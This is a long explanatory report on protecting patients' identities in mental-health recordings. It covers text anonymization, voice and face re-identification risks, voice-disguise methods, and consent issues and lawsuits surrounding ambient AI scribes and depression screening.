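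Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, used language models to assess therapists' work in 420 real sessions with people who had schizophrenia or other illnesses involving psychosis. They transcribed the sessions on their own machines, masked the text with Presidio and ran the models locally. Presidio's weakness matters less here than if they had published the transcripts.

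### Rewriting instead of deleting

A language model can change details in a story as well as delete names from it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several methods on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews in which earlier tests had identified the speaker or a small group, such as a paper's authors. That looser criterion is one reason the count differs from the 43 matches above. The paper also introduced AURA, a method in which a model with web search looks for details that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites those passages until it can no longer infer the details or reaches a set limit. The software then generates several replacements for the changed passages and chooses among the results, prioritizing privacy over detail.

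The researchers tried to re-identify the speakers with three models, so the table gives a range for each method. "Detail kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs that another model could still recover. Each pair combines a fact about a speaker's background with something that speaker said about their work or views.

| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
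| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes plus risks specific to each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The random replacement uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one word of the original can affect the output. It is the only method in the table with a formal guarantee, but at the strictest setting the output retained nothing useful. The detailed instruction specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and it left about twice as many speakers identifiable as the short instruction did.

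AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but its main strength, a search for details that connect to the public web, is less useful for therapy. The search could miss Karen's twins if nobody had written about them online, even though her sister would recognise them immediately. It could also send session details to outside companies.

*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) anonymizes psychiatric case histories without depending on a web search. A language model running on local computers turns the history into a graph that links symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past events. The links record how these relate, such as which drug treated which symptom, and the graph gives timings relative to the latest visit instead of dates. The software then changes the patient's age, test results and life events within clinical limits, but keeps the links and timings. The model writes a new history from the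 altered graph. Karen might become a bank manager who lost a pregnancy and, a week later, found out that her brother had been stealing from their parents.

Five psychiatrists read ten original cases, then compared Anonpsy's versions with ordinary rewrites by the same language model. They rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a person. Anonpsy averaged 1.54 and the ordinary rewrites 2.80. No Anonpsy version scored above 3. In the one case where two psychiatrists gave it a 3, they cited a rare diagnosis, Lyme disease, which colleagues might remember even if the other details were changed.

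Anonpsy mostly preserved the clinical content. On another ten cases, the psychiatrists' own diagnoses matched the official ones about equally well whether they read Anonpsy's version, the ordinary rewrite or the original. They judged the official diagnosis consistent with the text 90% of the time for Anonpsy and 96% for each of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten cases are too few to rule out a real loss. Lim and Kim also warn that unconstrained rewriting can change the illness described, for example by turning delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur.

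These results are promising, but the cases came from a published textbook and are tidier than clinical notes or an hour-long conversation. The psychiatrists also gave only their opinion of the risk, and no one who knew a patient tried to identify them from the text.

Anonpsy replaces the patient's wording with a model's, which is a drawback for depression screening that those ratings did not measure. Depressed patients in the primary-care visits described earlier used "I" and "me" more often, so the rewritten text might help to teach diagnosis but would be a poor source for learning how depressed people talk. It also would not match the recording, and releasing the original audio with it would reveal both Karen's story and her voice.

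## Removing identity from voices and faces

Karen's voice could identify her even if every name and date were removed from her transcript. Her colleagues would recognise it in seconds, and software can match it to other recordings of her, whatever she is saying.

### How software matches voices

A voiceprint is a numerical summary of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker. To make voiceprints, developers train a neural network on recordings of many people until it can tell them apart. The network then converts any new recording into a list of numbers. ECAPA-TDNN, a freely available network, produces a list of 192. Two recordings of the same person should yield similar lists even if the person says different things.

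The software then scores how similar two lists are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true matches but produces more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal. If it is 5%, the software misses 5 of every 100 pairs of recordings that come from one person and wrongly matches 5 of every 100 pairs that come from two people. At 50%, the software does no better than chance, so people who build voice disguises want a high rate.

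Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report on a 2024 competition to build such disguises. On undisguised audiobook speech, they measured equal error rates of 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women, an average of 4.6%.

### What the DAIC-WOZ files contain

Anyone who has the DAIC-WOZ files can make voiceprints of the participants. According to *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, USC ICT's guide to the files, the institute zeroed out the audio of identifying phrases. It left the rest of each participant's head-mounted microphone recording unchanged. The corpus did not have to meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, which treats voiceprints as identifiers.

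The institute releases measurements of each frame instead of the video itself: the positions of 68 points on the face, the direction of each eye's gaze, the position and angle of the head, and the activity of facial muscles. It also provides a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). To compute one, software divides a 112-by-112-pixel image of the participant's face into small squares and records how strongly the edges in each square run in each direction, which produces 4,464 numbers.

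An extended version of the corpus adds another kind of facial data. USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database* describes files containing the outputs of ResNet and VGG, two standard image-recognition networks, when run on images of each face.

### Whether the measurements can reveal a face

Researchers have turned HOG descriptors back into pictures for more than a decade. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) did so for everyday objects, and people could interpret the results more easily than the usual HOG diagrams. An attacker may not need a picture, though, because *Generation of Gradient-Preserving Images allowing HOG Feature Extraction* (2021) used HOG descriptors directly for face recognition. The attacker could compute descriptors from named photographs and look for the closest match.

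The other measurements carry some risk too. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) cites work that reconstructed faces from landmarks, the same kind of data as the 68 points. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes rebuilding lifelike faces from the facial equivalent of voiceprints. The ResNet and VGG files may reveal less if nobody trained those networks to tell faces apart. Still, these results undermine the assurance on several face-recognition companies' websites, reported in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022), that stolen face data would leak nothing sensitive because it was only numbers.

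People also have recognisable ways of moving. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) describes a model of Zelenskyy's mannerisms, built to expose fake videos of him. The model uses facial muscle activity, head position and gaze from OpenFace, the same family of software that produced DAIC-WOZ's measurements. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026), software identified the right person 72.6% of the time from continuous gaze data alone. The paper warns that the data did not include separate sessions, so the software might not recognise the same person on another day.

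None of these experiments used DAIC-WOZ, so the risk to its participants is plausible but untested. The HOG files seem the most revealing of the facial data because they preserve the outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth over thousands of frames. But an attacker would probably start with the voice recordings, which need no reconstruction.

Altering the video is another option. Mandal and colleagues describe software that redraws a face in an artificial style while keeping its emotional expression, which matters for studying depression. Other tools make subtle changes to confuse face-recognition systems, but those changes can stop working once a system adapts to them.

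### Searching for a speaker among thousands

An ordinary threshold produces too many false matches in a large search. With an error rate of 4.6%, comparing one unknown voice with 7,000 named ones would produce about 320 false matches. Anyone trying to identify strangers therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will miss more true matches.

Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) simulated such a search at the Mayo Clinic in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*. They used VoxCeleb, a public collection of clips from YouTube interviews with 7,363 celebrities. In each run, they drew one group of speakers to represent named voices gathered from the web and a smaller group to represent anonymous patients in a shared dataset, with only five speakers in both. The software compared every anonymous voice with every named one.

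With about 100,000 comparisons, about 98% of the software's matches were right (0.02 false matches for each true one). About half were right at 3 million comparisons, and about 41% at 6 million (1.41 false matches for each true one). The software found roughly two of the five shared speakers whatever the size of the search.

Comparing the 189 DAIC-WOZ speakers with all 7,363 celebrities would take about 1.4 million comparisons. If five participants were among the celebrities, the study's average of one false match per 2.5 million comparisons suggests that a little over three-quarters of the matches would be right. But people who answered a Craigslist advertisement probably weren't among the celebrities, and if none were, every match would be wrong.

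Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk appears small because many people have no named recordings online and most recipients of medical data have no reason to identify anyone. This is a fair conclusion about attackers trying to identify as many people as possible, but it is less reassuring when an attacker is looking for a particular person. The researchers point out that an attacker who knows that someone took part needs only a recording of that person's voice. An ex-husband with an old voicemail could search DAIC-WOZ with only 189 comparisons.

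The simulation also gave the attacker only one clip of each anonymous speaker, whereas DAIC-WOZ keeps a participant's whole interview in one folder. Averaging many clips would normally produce a better voiceprint. Matching got worse when Wiepert and colleagues pooled recordings of Mayo patients, but their pool included long vowels and repeated syllables that sound little like normal speech, while DAIC-WOZ contains only conversation.

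They also assumed that the attacker knew nothing else about the speakers. The DAIC-WOZ files give each participant's gender. If both groups were half men and half women, comparing only speakers of the same gender would halve the number of comparisons.

Some features of the study probably exaggerated the risk. The network had already trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings, which made it unusually good at recognising those speakers. It did worse on recordings of Mayo patients reading or repeating set material. When it compared repeated sentences, only 66.5% of its matches were right, even though each search involved just 27,500 comparisons. Most of those patients had abnormal speech, which may have made them harder to tell apart. DAIC-WOZ's volunteers probably sound more like the people in VoxCeleb.

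The risk can also grow after a dataset's release. Wiepert and colleagues warn that companies might build search engines for voices, as some have for faces. A patient who agrees to release a recording today cannot know how well such a tool will work in ten years.

### Ways to disguise a voice

Disguising the voice before sharing a recording would make such searches harder. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, tested the main methods on clinical recordings.

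The simplest method is a pitch shift, which raises or lowers the whole voice by a fixed amount. Cui and colleagues raised men's voices by three semitones and lowered women's by three. This keeps the words, pauses and rhythm, but someone who guesses the amount can shift the voice back.

Formants are the resonances of a speaker's throat and mouth, and their frequencies depend partly on the size and shape of those passages. One way to shift formants is to cut the audio into short slices, find the frequencies in each slice, stretch them by 10% and reassemble the sound. The result resembles the same speech from a person with a differently sized throat and mouth. Another way is to model the throat and mouth as a filter, move the filter's resonances and pass the original buzz of the vocal folds through it. Both methods keep the timing of the speech.

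Voice conversion uses a neural network to regenerate speech in someone else's voice. Cui and colleagues took the new voices from a public collection of Mandarin speech and gave each speaker in a conversation a different one. The words and timing stay roughly the same, but much of the original intonation is lost.

Resynthesis discards all of the original sound. Speech recognition produces a transcript, software masks any names in it, and a text-to-speech program reads the result aloud in a new voice. This also discards pauses, sighs and changes of pace. Kang and colleagues got their best results on DAIC-WOZ by relying mainly on timing, which resynthesis would remove.

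The competition that Tomashenko and colleagues describe shows that a strong disguise can remove much of the emotion from a voice. The best-protected of the 36 entries used resynthesis and reached an equal error rate of 49.5%. Software recognised 71% of the emotions in a set of acted conversations before the disguise and 30.6% afterwards, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. After the disguise, it missed nearly all the sadness. Other entries kept more emotion but protected identity less well.

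Attackers can adapt to a disguise. The competition's organisers assumed that an attacker would have the same disguise software, run known voices through it and train a new recognition model on the results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) invited other teams to build better attackers, and the best cut the equal error rates by 25% to 44%. For four disguises, the rate fell from an apparent 40% or more to between 20% and 30%. Tomashenko and colleagues cite evidence that the timing of speech can give away a disguised speaker, so keeping the pauses that help to detect depression may also help an attacker.

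Therapy recordings add a complication because they include at least two people. Researchers have mostly tested disguises on one speaker at a time, but people in conversation interrupt and talk over each other. The therapist's voice also needs protection, because knowing the therapist would narrow down who the patient might be. A therapist who appears on podcasts would be easier to identify than most patients.

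Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023), in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, changed the screening model instead of the recording. During training on DAIC-WOZ, they penalised the model for retaining information that identified the speaker. This halved speaker identification accuracy, and the model detected depression slightly better than earlier audio-only models. The technique could help prevent models from learning to recognise speakers instead of depression, but anyone who obtained the recordings would still hear the original voices.

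### Choosing a disguise for each task

Cui and colleagues built CASA, which uses a language model to choose how to hide a person's identity. The system reads a description of the clinical task, picks a method, measures the results and makes up to seven adjustments if they fall short. It also stores a record of what worked for other tasks, which cut the average number of attempts from 2.27 to 1.56.

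The researchers tested CASA on 14 tasks in five languages, covering mental illness, dementia and voice disorders, among other conditions. To succeed at a task, CASA had to meet three criteria:

- an equal error rate of at least 20%;
- where the task required redaction, a score of at least 0.75 for finding sensitive words (the F1 score, which combines the share of sensitive passages found with the share of flagged passages that really were sensitive);
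- a loss of less than three percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, when software classified patients from the disguised speech.

CASA succeeded at all 14 tasks. The best single method succeeded at eight, but it could have succeeded at no more than 12, because two tasks required redaction, which no single method could do. SecureSpeech, an existing system that does both jobs, succeeded at four.

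Two of the datasets concern depression. MODMA holds recordings of 52 Mandarin speakers, who answered interview questions, read aloud and described pictures. The Androids Corpus has 118 Italian speakers and separates interviews from readings of an Aesop fable. Each table cell below gives the equal error rate followed by the balanced accuracy.

| Method | MODMA | Androids interviews | Androids readings |
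|---|---|---|---|
| Original voice | – / 78.2% | – / 85.3% | – / 69.9% |
| Pitch shift | over 52% / 78.7% | 31.9% / 85.2% | 33.0% / 64.0% |
| Formant change, by filter | 13.9% / 80.7% | 36.2% / 80.0% | 35.3% / 67.5% |
| Formant change, by stretching | 16.3% / 79.5% | 17.7% / 82.5% | 23.2% / 74.5% |
| Voice conversion | 44.5% / 77.3% | 48.3% / 77.4% | over 43% / 72.4% |
| Resynthesis from text | 33.5% / 84.2% | 43.1% / 89.6% | 46.0% / 51.6% |

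No single method met the criteria for both privacy and accuracy in all three columns, which supports choosing a disguise to fit the task. Resynthesis, for example, did well on the Androids interviews, presumably because the software could detect depression from what people said. In the readings, everyone said the same words, so removing the original voices reduced accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

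The accuracy figures had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across the five rounds of testing, so a three-point limit is a fine distinction to draw with so few people. CASA also uses accuracy scores to choose its methods, so some of its successes may be due to chance.

Cui and colleagues also tested CASA's disguises against two outside attackers. The first, a speaker-recognition model trained on disguised speech, had an average equal error rate of 33.8% across the 14 tasks. The second, a general speech model, compared 15 seconds of an original recording with 15 seconds of a disguised one and was wrong 44.1% of the time about whether the main speaker was the same.

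These attackers were probably weaker than a determined expert. The first had trained only on resynthesised speech, although CASA also uses other disguises. Both compared disguised voices with original ones, whereas the attacker in the VoicePrivacy competition first disguised the known voices to make them more like the recordings under attack. The high figure for pitch shifting on MODMA comes from a similar comparison, using a model that had not adapted to the disguise, so it is little guide to how well pitch shifting protects against someone who reverses it.

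### Whether 20% is anonymous

An equal error rate of 20% leaves an attacker with a lot of information. Suppose someone disguised all 189 DAIC-WOZ voices to that level, and the ex-husband knew that his former wife was among them. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equal, the software would have an 80% chance of flagging her, along with about 38 of the other 188 participants. Without the disguise, at an error rate of 4.6%, it would flag about nine others. The disguise helps, but he could still rule out most participants and then search the remaining transcripts for a story he knew.

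The same rate offers even less protection if there is only one suspect. A manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker in a disguised recording is a certain employee could correctly determine whether it is about 80% of the time.

An average can also hide people whom the disguise barely protects. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that the equal error rate can stay the same while the risk to particular speakers changes, and that it does not correspond to the tests European data-protection authorities set for anonymous data. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) describes measures closer to two of those tests. Linkability is the probability of matching a disguised sample to the right speaker. Singling out is the likelihood of isolating one person in the data, even without learning their name.

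An attacker can average the voiceprints from several utterances, so a disguise that works on one sentence may offer less protection over an hour of therapy. *VoxTubeS* (2026) therefore measures these risks for conversations of 1, 3 and 30 utterances.

A recording with an equal error rate of 20% is better described as de-identified than as anonymous. Even a rate of 50% would measure only how well the voice was disguised. The recording would still contain Karen's story, and CASA's redaction mainly targets names, numbers and addresses. An F1 score of 0.75, the minimum for success, could mean that the software missed a quarter of the sensitive passages. CASA scored higher, 0.861, on calls to a Beijing crisis line, but still missed some.

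Clinical experts gave the disguised recordings average ratings above 4 out of 5 for suitability for sharing with outside researchers under a data-use agreement, which is a much easier standard to meet than public release. Cui and colleagues have already shared one disguised dataset with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where two of them work. It comes from 1,223 adolescents in a study of suicide risk. In the version an expert reviewed, CASA had disguised the voices but not redacted the words, even though the adolescents were describing themselves.

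### Sharing measurements instead of recordings

A research team can also withhold the audio and video and share only measurements. *AdoDAS* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a competition to detect depression, anxiety and stress in 6,000 children and adolescents from ten schools. Each participant read a set passage aloud, then talked about the previous day, a happy memory and a sad memory. Guardians gave written consent, and the students agreed to take part.

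Competitors received acoustic measurements, head and body positions, descriptions of facial behaviour, and the outputs of neural networks run on the speech and video. They also received automatic transcripts of the three open answers, which the organisers describe as anonymised.

Withholding the recordings makes casual recognition harder, because nobody can play them. But the acoustic files include mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the sound in each short slice of speech. Mandal and colleagues cite research that reconstructed speech from such coefficients. The organisers aligned their measurements to 25 per second, compared with 100 for the acoustic files in DAIC-WOZ, and the coarser timing might make reconstruction harder. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that withholding recordings "does not establish anonymity or formal privacy" and call for tests of how much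 the released data reveals about people's identities.

The data were still useful for research. The organisers' own model had an average F1 score of 0.46 across the three conditions, and the best of 95 eligible teams reached 0.59. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and a score of 0.59 means that even the winning model made many errors. Outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy the missing recordings would have added, because the organisers did not publish a comparison with models trained on them.

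The transcripts may pose the greater risk to these students, since a classmate might recognise a sad memory without hearing a voice or seeing a face.

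## Consent to be recorded and screened during care

Redaction and voice disguises cannot guarantee that a patient stays anonymous, so it matters what the patient agreed to before the recording began.

### What makes consent valid

A patient's "yes" is valid consent only if the clinic gives the relevant information, such as who can hear the recording and how long the clinic keeps it, and the patient understands it. The patient must also have capacity, meaning the mental ability to weigh the choice. The agreement must be voluntary, and the patient must not lose any care by refusing. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) give a similar list for research in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*. They suggest checking understanding with short quizzes, because people rarely read the terms they accept online.

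Most people with depression can decide whether to be recorded. A patient in crisis may not be able to, and an exhausted patient may agree because arguing takes effort.

Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY does not want that conversation recorded and declines the clinic's ambient scribe on a form stating that refusal will not affect care. At the visit, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor says, "I rely on this technology", and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and later says there are no other questions.

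XY knew enough to refuse and had already done so, but gave in to avoid an awkward moment with someone whose help they needed. The form's promise was also weak, because the assistant did not know how a visit without the scribe would work. XY went home without asking about the symptoms.

The legal duty to disclose is narrower than the ethical one. US doctors often have to disclose only the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding about a treatment. Gerke and Simon conclude that this standard probably does not require a doctor to mention a scribe that only transcribes, since the scribe is not a treatment and plays no part in the doctor's decisions.

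### Three separate permissions

A clinic may want permission to record the conversation, have software write the notes, and have software score the patient for depression. Each can happen without the others. A therapist may record a session only to review it with a supervisor. A doctor may dictate notes to software after the patient has left. Software could score a live call without saving the audio.

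Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, who reported visits with an ambient scribe. Of these patients, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7% with it helping to plan treatment, and 30.1% with it helping to diagnose them. A depression score is closer to a diagnosis than routine notes are, so a clinic that took agreement to a scribe as agreement to a score would probably be wrong about many of its patients.

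Jacobson and colleagues suggest letting research participants accept or refuse each kind of data collection separately. This limits research, because some predictions require several kinds of data at once. It should be less of a problem in a clinic, since a scribe can write notes just as well with a depression score switched off.

### What patients accept and what they hold back

Patients are less willing to accept a scribe when they know more about it. In the NYU survey, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed after a brief description, but only 57 (55.3%) agreed after a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. This suggests that about a third of those who agreed after the brief description lacked information that mattered to them. The respondents were mostly graduates, were 37 years old on average, and took part through a paid research app, so other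 patients might answer differently.

In one survey, most patients also wanted more than one chance to decide. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) asked 54 patients at a British fracture clinic how often a clinic should seek consent to use ambient AI. Of these, 24 chose every time the clinic used it, 12 chose every visit, and six chose once for all future visits. The other 12 did not want it used at all. But 13 patients said they would rather not be told when a clinic used it, so frequent requests may annoy some patients.

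Recording may also change what people say. In the NYU survey, 35.0% expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% when discussing sexual health and 51.5% when discussing illegal activity. At the fracture clinic, 16 patients thought they would be less open and 24 disagreed. If patients hold back, recording could make depression harder to detect, because both the clinician and the software would have less information.

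These are people's predictions about themselves, not measurements of what they said. A better test would record a randomly chosen half of visits and compare the problems listed in clinicians' own notes for recorded and unrecorded visits. The virtual interviewer experiments do not show whether recording changes what people say, because they varied who people thought was listening, not whether a recording existed.

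People seem fairly willing to have a mental health screen when someone offers it openly. In *AI-based early mental health screening for local public officials*, 84.9% of 126 respondents said they would take part if they had regular opportunities to assess themselves, although only 3.2% had tried such a tool. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Prevention-Focused Screener for Perinatal Depression Risk*, a study of a questionnaire for people receiving pregnancy care, 236 of 255 participants said they would be comfortable sharing the results with their care team. These findings provide little evidence about whether people would accept software that scores a conversation without the speaker's knowledge.

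### Whether accepting a recorded visit means accepting screening

A clinic could defend scoring a recorded visit without asking again. The argument goes like this:

1. The patient has agreed to let a clinician listen and to let software process a recording of the visit.
2. Clinicians already judge patients' moods from their voices, and nobody expects them to ask first.
3. Depression software makes the same kind of judgement from the same conversation.
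4. Someone who accepts a judgement as part of their care also accepts other tools for making it.
5. So a patient who accepts a recorded visit has accepted depression screening.

In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some participants thought their agreement to treatment already covered AI analysis of their data. Others wanted to approve particular uses, or every use. The law offers some support for the view that agreeing to treatment is enough. According to Gerke and Simon, informed-consent law mostly does not require doctors to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation.

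The third premise is the weakest. A doctor who hears a flat voice can ask about it, and may forget the impression if the answer is reassuring. Software produces a number that a clinic can store and other people can read years later. Developers also market these tools as detecting more than a clinician does. Kintsugi quoted a customer who said that voice analysis "detects unseen stress and depression". If so, the software does something that clinicians' ordinary listening does not.

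Patients can't object to a voice score they don't know about. This makes voice scoring different from using a stethoscope, which also picks up things a doctor would otherwise miss. Doctors don't ask patients to sign a form before using a stethoscope, but patients can see it, know roughly what it is for and can object. A PHQ-9 also gives them some control, because they can leave a question blank.

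The fourth premise is too broad. A patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to a drug test on the same sample, even if the result would help the doctor. Courts have treated consent to a recording as limited by its purpose. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which patients had signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act. The case is only a partial guide because depression screening, unlike sales training, is a medical purpose.

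A more practical defence is that asking permission would miss the people who most need screening, since some hide their symptoms out of shame. The pregnancy study partly supports this, since participants at risk of moderate to severe depression were less comfortable sharing their answers, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 5 for the others. But a 4 meant they agreed they would be comfortable, so asking openly would probably still reach many of them. Patients may also have good reasons to hide symptoms, like the service members who feared losing their security clearances.

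The argument supports the weaker conclusion that a clinic may not need a long signed form every time it uses new software, but it does not justify leaving patients unaware of the score.

### Screening in the background

Kintsugi made its pitch to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

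Kintsugi told the committee that its tool "runs quietly in the background" and is "invisible to the patient". The slides contained nothing about notice or consent, or about what Dreavita or other customers told their patients, though "invisible" may have meant only that the patient has no form to fill in. A standard warning that a call "may be recorded" would not be enough, because it doesn't inform patients that the recording will be used to score them for depression.

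Kintsugi had a serious argument for making screening effortless. It told the committee that fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening, whereas its tool could give a usable result for 65% of patients. Asking permission would reduce that figure but keep much of the gain. If 81.6% of patients agreed, as they did with the brief description in the NYU survey, the tool would give a result at about 53% of visits. That share would fall to about 36% if 55.3% agreed, and to about 20%, still five times the current rate, if only the 30.1% who were comfortable with AI diagnosis agreed. These estimates assume that clinics offered the tool at every visit and that it worked equally often for everyone who agreed.

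### Kaiser therapists and the Abridge scribe

Clinicians cannot inform patients properly if they lack the information themselves. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and care provider, say this has happened with Abridge, an ambient scribe that takes notes but does not screen for depression. Kaiser announced in 2024 that it would introduce Abridge at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, and clinicians can use it in mental health visits.

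The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser requires clinicians to obtain consent, but several therapists said the process does not explain where the recordings go, how long they are kept, or who has access. They said this was partly because Kaiser had not answered their own questions. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, recalled managers telling her, "We are compliant. That's it." Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, said that when a colleague raised concerns, a supervisor called it unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

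Therapists also described pressure to use the scribe. Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues whom Kaiser is investigating over late notes or heavy caseloads, said managers often recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She also said clinicians learn to tell patients the tool will reduce burnout and give doctors more time with their families, which can make patients feel guilty about refusing. Pacheco's own doctor told her that Abridge would be on, without asking for her consent. She refused and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed some discomfort and later changed doctors.

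Kaiser said that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent". It also said it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, meets HIPAA's requirements and does not use the data to train AI models. A spokesperson told Proof News that the tool is optional for both clinicians and patients (*Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*). Kaiser researchers have reported that AI scribes saved clinicians in Northern California more than 15,700 hours of documentation in a year. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that Abridge's draft notes were "pretty darn good", but she wanted the audio destroyed once she had finished with it.

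Marcucci-Morris sits on the bargaining committee of a union that wants limits on AI, so she has a reason to stress the tool's problems. But Lawrence and colleagues found that many NYU clinicians were also unsure how their scribe's data were stored. One NYU doctor reported patients saying, "Anything to help you, Doc", which fits Marcucci-Morris's worry that patients agree as a favour. Kaiser's reply covers whether patients know about the recording, but not whether they know what happens to it afterwards. A therapist could explain the 14-day limit in one sentence, but Kaiser declined to give Proof News a figure.

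### Recording-consent laws and the scribe lawsuits

Many US states let one participant record a conversation without telling the others. *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025), by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres, describes New York as generally one of these "one-party consent" states. A therapist's own consent could therefore satisfy the state's eavesdropping law, but a health system can require more. NYU Langone, for example, required clinicians to get each patient's spoken consent.

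California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before it is recorded, including a husband who accompanies a patient to an appointment. UC San Diego Health asks patients for written consent every year and everyone in the room for spoken consent at each visit, according to Briefly's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*.

Few states have rules specifically for ambient scribes, as the urgent-care journal JUCM points out. However, Proof News reports that Illinois, Maine and Colorado ban using AI to record or transcribe a therapy session unless the patient consents.

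Patients have sued several health systems over their use of Abridge. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, describes a case against Sharp in San Diego. Jose Saucedo says he discovered that he had been recorded when he read his appointment notes. According to the lawsuit, Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they had been told about the recording and had consented, even when nobody had discussed it with them. It also says the clinic apologised and told Saucedo that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Sharp declined to comment.

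Sharp, a health system, may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, according to an estimate in the lawsuit against it. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is higher, according to Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Damages for one violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million, but a court would first have to find that Sharp broke the law.

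The law firm Potter Handy filed its complaint in April 2026 on behalf of three patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems. The patients say they received no clear notice that an AI tool would record their visits and send the audio to outside servers. Sutter said it takes privacy seriously and carefully evaluates its technology, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*.

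Similar cases have followed elsewhere. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a lawsuit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a November 2026 case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent whose two children had received care there, including mental health services, says nobody told the family about the scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

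Courts may also have to decide whether a scribe company is the clinic's tool or a separate listener. A federal court in California considered this question in the case of a Domino's customer who said she thought she was talking to an employee when an AI company called ConverseNow was recording the details of her pizza order. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that the court used a "capability" test, based on whether the company could use the conversation for its own purposes. The court refused to dismiss the case but did not find that ConverseNow broke the law. If other courts apply the test to scribes, a vendor's contractual right to use recordings could matter even if the vendor never exercised it.

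Patients may struggle to check what an AI scribe captured. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a Washington judge's ruling that the audio serves administrative purposes and is comparable to handwritten notes. A patient who disputes a statement that she consented might therefore be unable to obtain the recording that could prove her right.

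These lawsuits are about recording and sharing conversations, not scoring them for depression. A clinic could get everyone's consent to a recording, as California requires, without telling patients that software would score it for depression.

### A depression score added a year later

Suppose a therapy clinic asks its patients to sign a consent form for an ambient scribe, and most do. A year later, the vendor adds a depression score, which the software computes from the audio it already records and shows to the therapist after each session.

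A consent form signed before the screening feature existed still covers the recording and the notes, but patients could not have considered the feature when they signed. If the form mentioned only notes, it does not cover the depression score. If it said that software would "analyse your visit to support your care", the clinic would have a better legal defence, but few patients would have taken those words to mean that software would estimate from their voices whether they were depressed.

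The update also weakens the legal case for not mentioning the software, because that case assumed the scribe only transcribes. A depression score interprets the conversation and is meant to influence what the therapist does next. The law firm McDermott's guide *All About AI Scribes* advises health systems to review any scribe feature that offers clinical prompts, including whether the feature makes the software a medical device.

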